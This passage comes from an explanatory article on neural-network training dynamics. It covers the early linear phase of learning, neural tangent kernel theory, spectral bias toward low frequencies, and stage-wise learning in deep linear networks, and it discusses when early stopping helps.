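The curves did flatten in that order. At the step where the large network matched the performance of the two-layer network, the two-layer network explained 0.68 of the large network's information, compared with 0.20 for a random classifier of equal accuracy. At the corresponding steps for the deeper networks, the figures were 0.72 and 0.31 for four layers, and 0.72 and 0.40 for six. The margin over the baseline shrank from 0.48 to 0.32 as the small networks got deeper, and the phases for four and six layers were visibly less distinct than the linear one.

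One reason the group offered is that training a small network on the large one's final predictions may not find the small network that best explains the large one halfway through training. The other is that depth may be a poor measure of simplicity, which seems likely, because a six-layer network can also compute very simple functions. These runs also used a larger learning rate and SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, so they are not a strict continuation of the first experiments. The later results support a general drift from simple to complex, but the evidence for separate stages is much weaker than the evidence for the linear phase.

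### Whether the linear part is kept

After T₀ the network's accuracy kept rising, while the performance correlation stayed at about I(L;Y), which is all the information the linear classifier has about the label and therefore the highest value the correlation can reach. The correlation would have fallen if the network had replaced the linear part with something else, but it stayed flat even when training continued until the network fitted the whole training set.

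High accuracy accounts for some of this flatness. A perfect network has all the information that any classifier has about the labels, however it learned. Even a 95% accurate network whose errors are unrelated to those of an 80% accurate linear classifier would hold 80% of the linear classifier's information. The retention claim is therefore best tested on the first five vs last five task, where the four-layer network never came close to perfect accuracy on new images and the curve still did not drop. *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?* (Mangalam and Prabhu, 2019) reported a small exception in every dataset it examined, where the deep network never learned some examples that shallow models could learn. Other researchers have found that networks lose some abilities they acquire early in training.

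These runs, which used the datasets' original labels with no errors added, give little evidence that early stopping improves accuracy. A network stopped at T₀ is about as accurate as a linear classifier. On the first five vs last five task, that is 58%, while the 18-layer network eventually passed 90%. Test accuracy neither rose nor fell in the last stretch of training, when the networks were fitting the remaining training examples, so stopping before then would have saved computing time without improving the predictions.

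To show how a model can memorise noise and keep what it has already learned, the group proved a theorem about a linear model with d inputs, where d is very large. Only two inputs are non-zero in each example. The first input equals the label, +1 or −1, except in a fraction p of examples, where it has the wrong sign. The second is a 1 at a position chosen at random from the remaining d − 1, independently of the label. With far fewer than √d examples, almost certainly no two share a position, so the model can memorise each example using an input that is zero in all the others.

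Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them with the wrong sign, a million inputs, and all weights start at zero. Let w be the weight on the shared first input. To produce the correct label exactly, a clean example needs a private weight of size 1 − w and a wrong-signed one needs 1 + w. Gradient descent on squared loss only ever adds multiples of the training examples to the weights, and this ties the shared weight to the private ones:

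w = 90(1 − w) − 10(1 + w), which gives w = 80/101, or about 0.79.

The model now fits all 100 examples, with private weights of 0.21 for the clean ones and 1.79 for the others. A new example will almost always have its private input at a position that never occurred in training, where the weight is still zero. The prediction then depends only on the first input, unaffected by the memorised errors, and is right 90% of the time, the best any classifier can do on these data.

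In this example, the model is 90% accurate on new examples whenever training stops after the first step. This is because the shared weight is positive from that step on, as it moves towards 80/101 at a rate that does not depend on the private weights.

The theorem also covers other starting points if the private weights begin smaller than 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 here. This condition matters because weights at unused positions never change. If they started at random values of +1 and −1, they would outweigh the shared input in every new example. Accuracy would still reach 100% on the training set but would be 50% on new examples.

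Nakkiran and colleagues found the same dependence on the start in a small non-linear network. They prepared two sets of starting weights, each with 88% training accuracy. The training data were points that a straight line divides, with a tenth of the labels wrong. One set of weights came from 100 steps of ordinary SGD, and the other from fitting the network to the data plus extra randomly labelled points. Further training from the second start fitted the training set but did not improve accuracy on new points. SGD tends to keep what the network has already learned, whether or not it works on new points, and a random start happens to lead it first to something that does.

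One reviewer called the theorem a toy example with little relevance to the rest of the paper. The criticism is fair with respect to the linear phase. The theorem's model is linear throughout, and the part that survives is simple because it uses only one of a million inputs. The theorem shows that a model can memorise noise without destroying a useful pattern, but it doesn't show that deep networks memorise examples in a similarly harmless way.

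### Limits of the result

Later papers tend to simplify the finding. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of how networks learn from noisy data, describes networks as "starting with a linear model retained even to convergence". The experiments support a weaker claim, that some linear classifier makes many of the same correct predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues warned that the network's decision boundary may be very complex. They gave an example in which the data lay almost along a line and the labels came from a linear rule, with a tenth of them wrong. After a few hundred steps of SGD, the boundary was strongly curved everywhere except where the data were. The performance correlation can't detect this curvature because it is calculated only from predictions on inputs like those in the dataset. A network stopped early may therefore behave very differently from a linear model on unusual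 inputs.

All the tasks had two classes, partly because this makes the information measures easier to estimate. The group mentioned, without giving figures, preliminary results with more classes and preliminary signs that regularisation made no difference. They also used small learning rates, so it is unclear whether the phase is as distinct at the larger rates engineers often prefer. To find where the effect breaks down, a second reviewer suggested trying bad starting weights, another optimiser and unusual ways of parameterising the network, but the appendix covers only the bad starting weights.

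The linear phase also may not be the earliest. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks first move towards a constant output that ignores the input. For squared loss, this constant is the average of the training labels. A constant prediction has no mutual information with the label, so the Harvard measure would not detect the network learning it.

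Some tasks have no linear phase because there is nothing linear to learn. If every input is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of some subset of two or more of them, a parity, then no weighted sum of the inputs correlates with the label. Theodosis sketches why gradient descent gets stuck on such problems when the subset is unknown and may be large. There are 2^d parities on d inputs, all uncorrelated with one another, so any given function can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. The part of the gradient that could reveal the right subset is itself such a correlation, and its average square shrinks in proportion to 1/2^d, which is about one part in a billion for 30 inputs. A small network can represent the answer, and ordinary algebra finds it from about 60 noiseless examples, but gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. Natural images evidently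 have more linear structure than this, since a linear classifier reached 58% even on first five vs last five.

The reviewers disagreed about how new the finding was. One thought that earlier work, in which networks learned low frequencies first, already implied an almost linear start. This reviewer later conceded that the frequency results do not strictly explain the Harvard ones, but still found the observation unsurprising. The conference's summary of the reviews credited Nakkiran and colleagues with making "folklore knowledge" precise, which seems about right.

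Another complaint was that the paper didn't explain, even intuitively, why the linear phase happens. The group agreed and listed this question first among their open questions. A proof for wide two-layer networks followed within a year.

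## Why a wide network starts out linear

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that a two-layer network starts training with a linear phase if it is wide enough and its inputs have many dimensions. They treated early training as least-squares regression with a particular kernel, then showed that the kernel's strongest directions are linear functions of the input.

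### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a single example x′ with label y′. The weights move along ∇f(x′), the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. This also changes the output on any other input x, by about

η·(y′ − f(x′))·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). K(x, x′) is large when the same weights affect the outputs at x and x′ in the same way, so that correcting one prediction also moves the other. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself, so K(x, x′) is x·x′.

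The gradients of a network depend on its weights, so K usually changes during training. While the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, however, the gradients hardly change, and

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

This is linear regression with ∇f(x; w₀) as the features. Let K also stand for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples. With half the mean squared error as the loss, each step multiplies the vector of training errors by I − ηK/n. Along an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηs, so the spectral filter is the same as in least-squares regression. Training therefore fits the directions with large eigenvalues first.

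*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) uses a toy dataset that shows where a strong direction comes from. The dataset resembles the one in the Harvard group's theorem, but has no wrong labels. A linear model has four training examples, each with a private input and a shared input that matches every label. In the average gradient, the shared component is four times as large as any private one. If we flip signs so that every label is 1, the kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalue is 5 for moving all four predictions together and 1 for each way of moving them relative to one another. Without the shared input, all the eigenvalues are 1, and the model can only memorise the examples one by one.

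In a sufficiently wide network with the usual scaling, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so the kernel stays almost fixed. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends this result to convex losses other than squared error, when training includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values. The gap between the network and its linearised version then stays below a constant times (log m)^c/√m throughout training, where m is the width and c is a constant. Quadrupling the width roughly halves this bound. According to the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), the match in networks of practical size should hold early in training, improve with width and fade as the network's internal features change. The paper cites 2019 experiments by Lee and colleagues that showed the early match on CIFAR images.

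This does not yet explain the linear phase, because the linearised network is linear in its weights but not in its inputs. Its features ∇f(x; w₀) can be complicated functions of x, and a wide network with a fixed kernel can fit very irregular functions.

### The theorem of Hu and colleagues

The network in the theorem has d inputs and m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ vᵣ·φ(wᵣ·x/√d),

where φ is any common activation function, such as ReLU. The hidden units start in pairs that cancel each other, so the initial output is exactly zero. The inputs have mean zero and an average squared length of d, and no direction has a variance that grows with d. They must also be linear combinations of d independent components that rarely take extreme values. Gaussian inputs qualify. The labels can be anything between −1 and 1, including pure noise.

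Suppose gradient descent adjusts only the first layer, and both the width m and the number of examples n are at least of order d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and 1/4. The matching linear model uses the inputs and a constant, starts from zero and has the same learning rate. With high probability, the network's predictions stay close to those of the linear model at every step up to

T = c·d·log d/η,

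where c is a constant. The mean squared difference on the training examples shrinks as a power of d. The two models also agree on new inputs from the same distribution, but they may differ greatly on inputs unlike any in the data, as the Harvard group had warned.

If no direction of the data has a variance close to zero, the linear model has nearly converged by time T. The relevant eigenvalues of K/n are of order 1/d, so the error shrinks by a constant factor about every d/η steps. After log d such periods, it has fallen to a negative power of d.

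Many earlier NTK results required networks far wider than the number of examples, n. Here the width can be much smaller than n, and the network can move away from its initial kernel after T. When both layers learn, the theorem requires a larger width, of order d^(2+α), but this still does not depend on n.

### Why the linear term dominates

In high dimensions, two independent inputs are almost at right angles. If the d entries of each input are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the similarity ρ = x·x′/d between two different inputs has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.14 for d = 50 and 0.018 for d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. An input's similarity to itself is about 1.

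For a very wide ReLU network that trains only its first layer, the kernel is ρ times the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both inputs. This probability is 1/4 for inputs at right angles and 1/2 for identical ones. For inputs of length √d, the kernel is

K = ρ·(1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π) = ρ/4 + ρ²/2π + …

The term ρ/4 is the kernel of a linear model. At ρ = 0.14 it equals 0.035, while the quadratic term is 0.003. The quadratic term also has nearly the same average for every pair of inputs. This average acts as a constant feature, so the matching linear model includes one.

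The leftover terms are small for each pair of examples, but there are n² pairs, so their combined effect could still be large. Its measured size depends on the norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A symmetric 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of random +1s and −1s has a Frobenius norm of 10,000 but a spectral norm of only about 200, because the random signs mostly cancel when the matrix multiplies any vector. If every entry were +1, both norms would be 10,000.

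The leftover terms behave more like the random matrix. Their Frobenius norm is at least of order n/d, as large as the spectral norm of the linear part, but their spectral norm is at most of order n/d^(1+α). Each training step can widen the typical gap between the network's predictions and the linear model's by roughly η/n times the norm of these terms. Over d·log d/η steps, the Frobenius norm gives a bound of order log d on the gap, which is too weak to be useful when the labels are at most 1. The spectral norm gives a bound of order (log d)/d^α, which vanishes as d grows. The rest of the proof shows that the weights move too little by time T to change the kernel much.

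Hu and colleagues checked this step in a simulation with 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units. On their fitted curves, doubling d divides the spectral norm of the leftover by 2.4 and its Frobenius norm by 1.6. Doubling d also halves the linear part, so only the leftover's spectral norm shrinks faster than the linear part.

The theorem needs many examples because of the diagonal of the kernel matrix K. For an input paired with itself, K is 1/2, but the linear term is only 1/4. The remaining 1/4 lets the network change its prediction for one example without affecting the others, which memorising requires. This remainder adds 1/4 to every eigenvalue of K, while the linear term adds about n/(4d) along the linear directions, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With 20,000 examples and 50 dimensions, the linear term's contribution along those directions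 is about 400 times as large.

A linear model with d weights has at most d effective degrees of freedom, so if the label noise is independent across examples, it can fit only about d/n of the noise variance, or 0.25% in the same example. If early stopping halts training at the end of the linear phase, the network has therefore fitted very little noise, but it has also learned almost nothing non-linear.

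### Tests on synthetic data and photographs

Hu and colleagues first tested the theorem on 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs. A network with five hidden units supplied the labels, +1 or −1. They trained a network with 256 hidden units on 20,000 examples, using the S-shaped activation erf. For about 1,000 steps, its training and test losses were indistinguishable from those of the linear model. The outputs also matched on each of five randomly chosen test inputs, which is a stronger result than equal accuracy. The linear model then reached its optimum, while the network kept improving. In further runs, the two models differed less as the number of input dimensions grew.

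The second test used 10,000 training images of cats and horses from CIFAR-10. The researchers shrank each image to 8 × 8 pixels in three colours, or 192 numbers. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers, so the theorem for two-layer networks doesn't cover either. They split the test error into a part that a linear function of the inputs could remove and a part that it could not. For about 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same losses as the linear model, and they began to reduce the second part of the error only after that.

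The step count depends on the learning rate, which they kept very small for the same reason the Harvard group did. With 500 images per step, 1,000 steps are 50 passes through the training set. At an ordinary learning rate, the linear phase would take far fewer steps.

The agreement was also very good on full-size MNIST images and, for the fully connected network, on full-size CIFAR-10 images. For the convolutional network on full-size CIFAR-10, the agreement ended sooner. Hu and colleagues' result for convolutional networks covers only those with a single convolutional layer and filters longer than about √d, where d is the number of values in the input. A full-size CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55, but a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 inputs. Common filters may therefore be too small for the result to apply.

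The matching model sometimes needs one nonlinear feature. When the second layer learns, the kernel also contains a term that depends on each input's length. For ReLU, this adds the feature 0.40·‖x‖/√d. High-dimensional random inputs have nearly equal lengths, so the feature is almost constant and often makes no visible difference, but it matters when the labels depend on length. Hu and colleagues trained a ReLU network on labels equal to ‖x‖/√d plus a ReLU function of the input. A linear model with the length feature followed the network's test loss much better than one without it. The feature vanishes for erf, so it did not affect the other tests.

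In ReLU networks, the same feature makes the eigenvalue of K for the constant direction of order n, compared with n/d for the linear directions. These networks should therefore fit the average label before they fit anything linear, which agrees with the report that networks move first towards a constant output.

### Higher polynomial degrees

The kernel's expansion also predicts what the network learns after the linear phase. There are roughly d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k in d inputs, and they share the strength of the ρ^k term. Each has an eigenvalue of order 1/d^k, so learning it takes a time of order d^k. With 400 inputs, that time is about 400 for linear functions, 160,000 for quadratic ones and 64 million for cubic ones.

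*The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) proved this for kernel regression with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. When the training time t is well between d^j and d^(j+1), a model with unlimited data has learned the best polynomial approximation of degree j to the target. With n examples, where n is well between d^s and d^(s+1), the model follows the same path up to degree s and then stops improving, though its training error still falls to zero once t is much larger than n.

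In the simulations, d was 400 and n was 8,000, or d^1.5, which is enough to learn linear functions but not quadratic ones. One target was a quadratic polynomial in a single input, with a quarter of its mean square in the quadratic part. The theory predicts that the test error levels off near 0.25 while the training error goes to zero, and that only the model with unlimited data learns the quadratic part. The simulated curves showed these stages, though with smoother steps than in the limit of very large d. Random-feature networks, in which SGD trains only the last layer, behaved similarly.

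The theorem gives little reason to stop training early, even when the labels are noisy. Stopping before the model has learned degree s makes its predictions worse. After that point, training until the model fits every label, noise included, changes the test error by an amount that vanishes as d grows. The theorem doesn't cover sample sizes close to a whole power of d, where fitting the noise could do more harm.

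Faster training does not imply better predictions here either. Some targets stay the same when their d inputs are shifted cyclically. A kernel with this symmetry built in takes longer to fit the training set but predicts as if it had d times as many examples. With 400 inputs, 8,000 examples are equivalent to 3.2 million.

### Higher frequencies

When there are only one or two inputs, polynomial degree is less useful than frequency, which is how quickly a function oscillates. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They trained the network for 80,000 steps, using all the data at each step, with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step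 size for each weight. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases.

The network fitted the low frequencies first. Differences in amplitude could have explained this, so in another version of the experiment the amplitude increased with frequency, from 0.1 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The network still fitted the low frequencies first, although they contributed much less to the loss.

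Kernel theory accounts for this order. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that training splits into components along the eigenfunctions of the NTK, each learned at a speed set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, these eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, and an overparameterised network learns the lower-degree ones more easily. The harmonics are sines and cosines on a circle, while on a high-dimensional sphere those of degree one are the linear functions, so frequency bias and the linear phase are closely related there.

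In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalue for each frequency after adding the bias terms that an earlier analysis had left out. Without bias terms, the ReLU kernel above contains ρ and even powers of ρ but no ρ³ or ρ⁵, so a network with that fixed kernel would never learn the corresponding patterns.

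Frequency bias is a reason to stop early only for some kinds of noise. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of two MNIST classes and measured the validation error against the clean labels. A low-frequency wave worsened the best validation score because the network fitted it along with the true pattern. A high-frequency wave hardly affected the best score, which came early, before the network had fitted the wave. In a related experiment with mostly high-frequency noise, the validation loss was lowest at about step 200, then rose while the training loss kept falling.

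The shape of the data can weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues also placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the sine waves along the curve. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies more easily, because a function that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) also reports a bias towards low frequencies in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Although smooth functions come first, smoother functions are not always better. On CIFAR-10, changes that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower ones only near the examples of each class.

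### Real images have strong and weak directions

The theorems assume that the data isn't dominated by a few directions, but natural images are. Suppose one direction, such as overall brightness, accounts for 30% of the variance. Then the effective dimension, defined as the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares, is at most about 11, however many pixels there are. Many pairs of images are far from perpendicular.

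Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, proposed a formula for such data. If γ₁, γ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes, a polynomial with powers a₁, a₂, … along those axes has an eigenvalue of about

c_k·γ₁^a₁·γ₂^a₂·…,

where k is the total degree and c_k is a coefficient of the kernel. They proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and found that it matched kernels computed on several image datasets.

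When the input varies more along some axes than others, degree alone no longer determines the order in which the model learns patterns. Suppose two axes have variances 1 and 0.01, and each extra degree divides the coefficient by 10. Relative to the constant, the eigenvalue is 0.1 for the linear function of the high-variance axis, 0.01 for its quadratic function, and 0.001 for the linear function of the low-variance axis. The model therefore learns a quadratic pattern along the high-variance axis ten times faster than a linear pattern along the low-variance one. On real images, a network may start learning non-linear patterns before it has finished learning the linear ones.

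Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer ReLU networks whose internal features changed during training. Each network learned a single polynomial, on either Gaussian data or images from CIFAR-5m, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. The eigenvalue formula predicted which polynomials took longer, but the time grew as 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, rather than as 1/λ, as it does with a fixed kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, rather than 100 times. Because each network learned only one polynomial, the experiment does not show how polynomials interact when one network learns several.

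For kernels, the formula was more accurate on complex images than on simple ones. It was most accurate on CIFAR, less accurate on street-number photographs, and least accurate on MNIST and tabular data, whose distributions look less Gaussian. For the ReLU kernel, it also became less accurate as the effective dimension fell.

### Small starting weights and large steps

Very small starting weights can make a network linear for a different reason. An S-shaped activation is almost straight near zero (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997). If all the weights are small, every hidden unit operates in this straight part, so the network is nearly linear even with few inputs. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) reports such a phase in a network fitted to particle-scattering data. The phase could last a long time, and it ended when the hidden layers began to saturate, meaning that their units reached the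 flat parts of the activation. This explanation does not apply to ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero however small the weights are. Small weights also let the kernel change a great deal, which leads to the stepwise learning of deep linear networks.

Large steps can break the link with gradient flow. In least squares, a step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − ηs, so the error grows if s is above 2/η. In a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, which often rises during training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) divides training into phases by sharpness. In the stable phase, the sharpness is below 2/η and the weights approximately follow gradient flow. Once the sharpness is above 2/η, the output begins to oscillate along some direction. The analysis assumes that most of the error is gone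 by the end of the stable phase. If so, much of the early ordering still holds, but a learning rate that is too large from the start would leave no stable phase.

### Kernels that change during training

A fixed kernel leaves out most of what makes networks useful. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that, with a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its predictions change. One might expect a network whose kernel can change to have a shorter linear phase, or none.

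*Early learning in large residual networks* (Narovlansky and Hanin, 2026) examines this for very wide and deep networks with shortcut connections. Narovlansky and Hanin divided the output by the width rather than its square root, which forces the weights to move further and lets the kernel change even in an infinitely wide network. They then calculated the output after one, two and three steps of gradient descent, keeping terms up to first, second and third order in the learning rate, respectively.

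The kernel has not changed before the first step, so the output after that step matches the fixed-kernel prediction. It also matches after the second step, which Narovlansky and Hanin found surprising. The first corrections all contain an odd number of last-layer weights, and they average to zero because those weights are equally likely to start positive or negative. The first term that is not proportional to the labels appears at the third step.

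Even with this term, the network learns mainly a linear function of its inputs. Narovlansky and Hanin took the number of examples to infinity, then the number of inputs d, and found that quadratic and higher terms in the output are smaller than the linear one by increasing powers of d. In their experiments, |f(2x) + f(0) − 2f(x)|, which is zero for any linear function, fell as d grew. The early linear phase therefore does not depend on a frozen kernel. However, the calculation covers only the first few steps, and its Gaussian inputs have equal variance in every direction, unlike the images that Karkada and colleagues studied.

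Changes in the kernel matter more later in training. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), linearised networks often overestimate how many examples a task needs, because real networks can learn which features are relevant. The quadratic target of Ghosh and colleagues depends on only one of its 400 inputs. A fixed kernel treats all directions alike and cannot learn the quadratic part from 8,000 examples, but a network that learns which input is relevant may need far fewer examples than the kernel would. An engineer who used the kernel to predict when such a network's test error would stop falling could stop training too soon.

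## Deep linear networks, which learn one component at a time

Deep linear networks are the simplest networks whose kernel changes during training. They multiply the input by two or more weight matrices in a row, with nothing in between. With two layers, the output is

f(x) = W₂W₁x.

The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so the function is linear in x. The second layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it does change how the network trains. Suppose the two layers have single weights a and b, and the target is y = x. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit it exactly, but their midpoint (0, 0) does not, so the loss is not convex as it is in least squares. The slope of the loss with respect to a is also proportional to b, and vice versa, so each layer learns slowly while the other's weight is small.

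### The equation for one mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a formula for the whole course of training under gradient flow with squared loss. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every direction. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. The modes of C are the components the network has to learn, and each mode's singular value λ is its strength.

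Suppose the inputs describe living things by two numbers, one for animal (+1) or plant (−1) and one for large (+1) or small (−1), with all four combinations equally common. The network has to predict five properties, four equal to the first input and one equal to the second. C then has an animal–plant mode of strength √4 = 2, because four outputs share it, and a size mode of strength 1.

The formula also needs aligned starting weights. The first layer must send each mode's input direction to a hidden direction of its own, and the second layer must send that hidden direction to the mode's output direction. The modes then never interact. If a and b are the weights of one mode in the two layers, and the loss is half the mean squared error,

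da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab).

These equations keep a² − b² constant. If the layers start balanced, with a = b, they stay balanced, and the product θ = ab follows dθ/dt = 2θ(λ − θ). Halving the learning rate removes the factor of 2:

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. While θ is small it grows exponentially at rate λ, and it levels off as it approaches λ. From a starting value θ₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

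θ(t) = λ/(1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)·e^(−λt)),

which reaches half its final height at t = ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ.

Alignment is a strong assumption, because modes that share hidden units compete for them. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared the formula with simulations from small random weights. The task had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a five-level family tree. The formula approximated both the linear network and one with tanh units reasonably well, though they warned that the tanh result probably depends on the task.

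### Two modes and two waiting times

In the example with strengths 2 and 1, if both modes start at 0.001, the network has half-learned the animal–plant mode at about t = 3.8 and the size mode at about t = 6.9. If both start at 0.000001, the times are about 7.3 and 13.8.

With smaller starting weights, each mode begins to rise later, but the rise takes just as long. Dividing the starting value θ₀ by ten adds 2.3/λ to the half-learning time, which is 1.15 for the strong mode and 2.3 for the weak one. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/λ for any starting value. When θ₀ is 0.001, the weak mode begins its rise just before the strong one finishes. When θ₀ is 0.000001, the strong mode finishes well before the weak one begins.

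A single-layer model trained on the same data has no such stages. Whitened inputs have the same variance in every direction, so the model learns every mode at the same rate, with spectral filter 1 − e^(−t). It learns fastest at the start, so it has no plateau. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) notes that the model's weights travel in a straight line to the least-squares solution.

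The second layer therefore introduces a learning order that the inputs alone would not produce. This order depends on how strongly the inputs and outputs are related, which depends partly on the units used. If the fifth property were recorded on a scale with three times the spread, the size mode would have strength 3 and the network would learn it first.

### Stopping between the stages

Stopping training between the two half-learning times gives a model of approximately rank one. In the example, this model predicts the four animal–plant properties well and outputs nearly zero for the fifth. The table compares it with a least-squares model trained on unwhitened inputs whose variances are also 2 and 1, and stopped when it has fitted the same share of the strong direction.

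| Model | Stopping time | Share of strong component fitted | Share of weak component fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, start 0.001 | 5 | 92% | 13% |
| Least squares | 1.24 | 92% | 71% |
| Two layers, start 0.000001 | 10 | 99.6% | 2% |
| Least squares | 2.75 | 99.6% | 94% |

The two-layer network can fit one of these two directions almost completely while leaving the other almost untouched, which least squares cannot do because it shrinks every direction gradually. Smaller starting weights make this separation sharper. At time t, the network has learned roughly the modes with strength above ln(1/θ₀)/t, which is 1.4 in the third row.

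The window for stopping can be narrow. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, calculated it for a closely related model that fits a symmetric matrix Y by a product UUᵀ. If the strengths are distinct and the starting weights are small enough, then for each k the product is close to the best rank-k approximation of Y during some interval of time. For aligned weights, strengths of 2 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, a starting value of about 0.00025 meets their condition for "small enough". With strengths of 2 and 1.8, the condition requires about 4 × 10⁻²⁵, so in practice the network learns the two modes together.

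As in least squares, whether early stopping helps depends on which modes contain the signal. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) note in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that the order of learning helps only when the modes learned first are signal rather than sampling noise. In the example with living things, the weak mode is also signal, so stopping before the network learns it makes the fifth property wrong and brings no benefit.

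With a starting value of 0.000001, the loss in the example falls by only 3% between t = 9 and t = 10, although it later falls to zero. An early-stopping rule with too short a patience period would end training on this plateau, whether or not the remaining mode was worth learning.

### Random starting weights

Networks in practice don't start aligned with the data. Martin and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, in which one layer starts at zero and the other at small random weights. In the first phase, called silent alignment, the network's singular directions turn towards those of C while its output and loss hardly change. This phase takes about the same time however small the starting weights are. The singular values grow only later, after a delay proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale. From then on, the network follows the same threshold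 rule as in the aligned case, until it runs out of hidden units for further modes.

The loss therefore gives a poor picture of early progress, and accuracy can also be misleading. Gusev and colleagues trained classifiers from very small weights and found that accuracy often rose early, fell, and recovered much later, a pattern they call an accuracy well. It appeared in two- and three-layer linear networks and ReLU networks on MNIST, and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but not in a single-layer linear network on MNIST.

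In a two-layer linear network with random weights, the average output along a mode of strength s is at first proportional to sinh(2sτ), where τ is training time. For small τ this is about 2sτ, so all the modes have the right relative sizes. The class scores are tiny, but in a wide enough network the highest is usually that of the correct class. Later the growth becomes exponential, and the stronger modes grow faster. With strengths 2 and 1, the ratio between the modes rises from 2 at the start to 55 at τ = 2, and the output is close to rank one before it is large enough to affect the loss.

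A rank-one classifier multiplies one fixed list of class scores by a number that depends on the image. It can choose only the class with the highest score in the list when the number is positive, or the class with the lowest when it is negative. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 20%. Accuracy recovers as the other modes grow. Gusev and colleagues studied one family of tasks in which the network memorises a random table. They proved that, in the limit of very small starting weights and large, sufficiently wide networks, accuracy goes to 100%, then to 0, and back to 100%.

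This complicates both the ordering and stopping claims. The output grows in size one mode at a time, but the predicted class depends on all the modes at first and only later on a single one. An engineer who stops at the first fall in accuracy keeps the early classifier. In some narrow networks trained on random tables, that classifier was much more accurate than the one at the end of training. In other cases the final classifier is as good or better, and a rule that waits a little too long would stop during the temporary drop in accuracy.

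### Saddles and the paths between them

The plateaus in the loss come from saddle points. Suppose the network in the example has learned the animal–plant mode, and both weights of the size mode, a and b, are exactly zero. The slope of the loss with respect to a is proportional to b, and vice versa, so both slopes are zero and training stops. The remaining loss is (1 − ab)²/2, which falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. Training from small weights passes close to this saddle, stays near it for a time that depends on how small a and b still are, and then leaves. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, this happens repeatedly, and in this example the network's rank rises from zero to one to two.

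Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Latham (not the Zhang group that ran the random-label experiments) propose that the same mechanism produces stages in many kinds of network. Their argument has three parts.

Any wider network provably contains the solutions of a narrower network of the same type. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit, where its gradient is zero. A two-unit network can compute the same function if both units copy the original's input weights and split its output weight between them. Every gradient in the wider network is then equal or proportional to one in the narrow network, so it is also zero. The second unit can instead be left at zero. If the narrow network could not fit the data, the wider network can usually fit it better, and under mild conditions the copied solution is a saddle.

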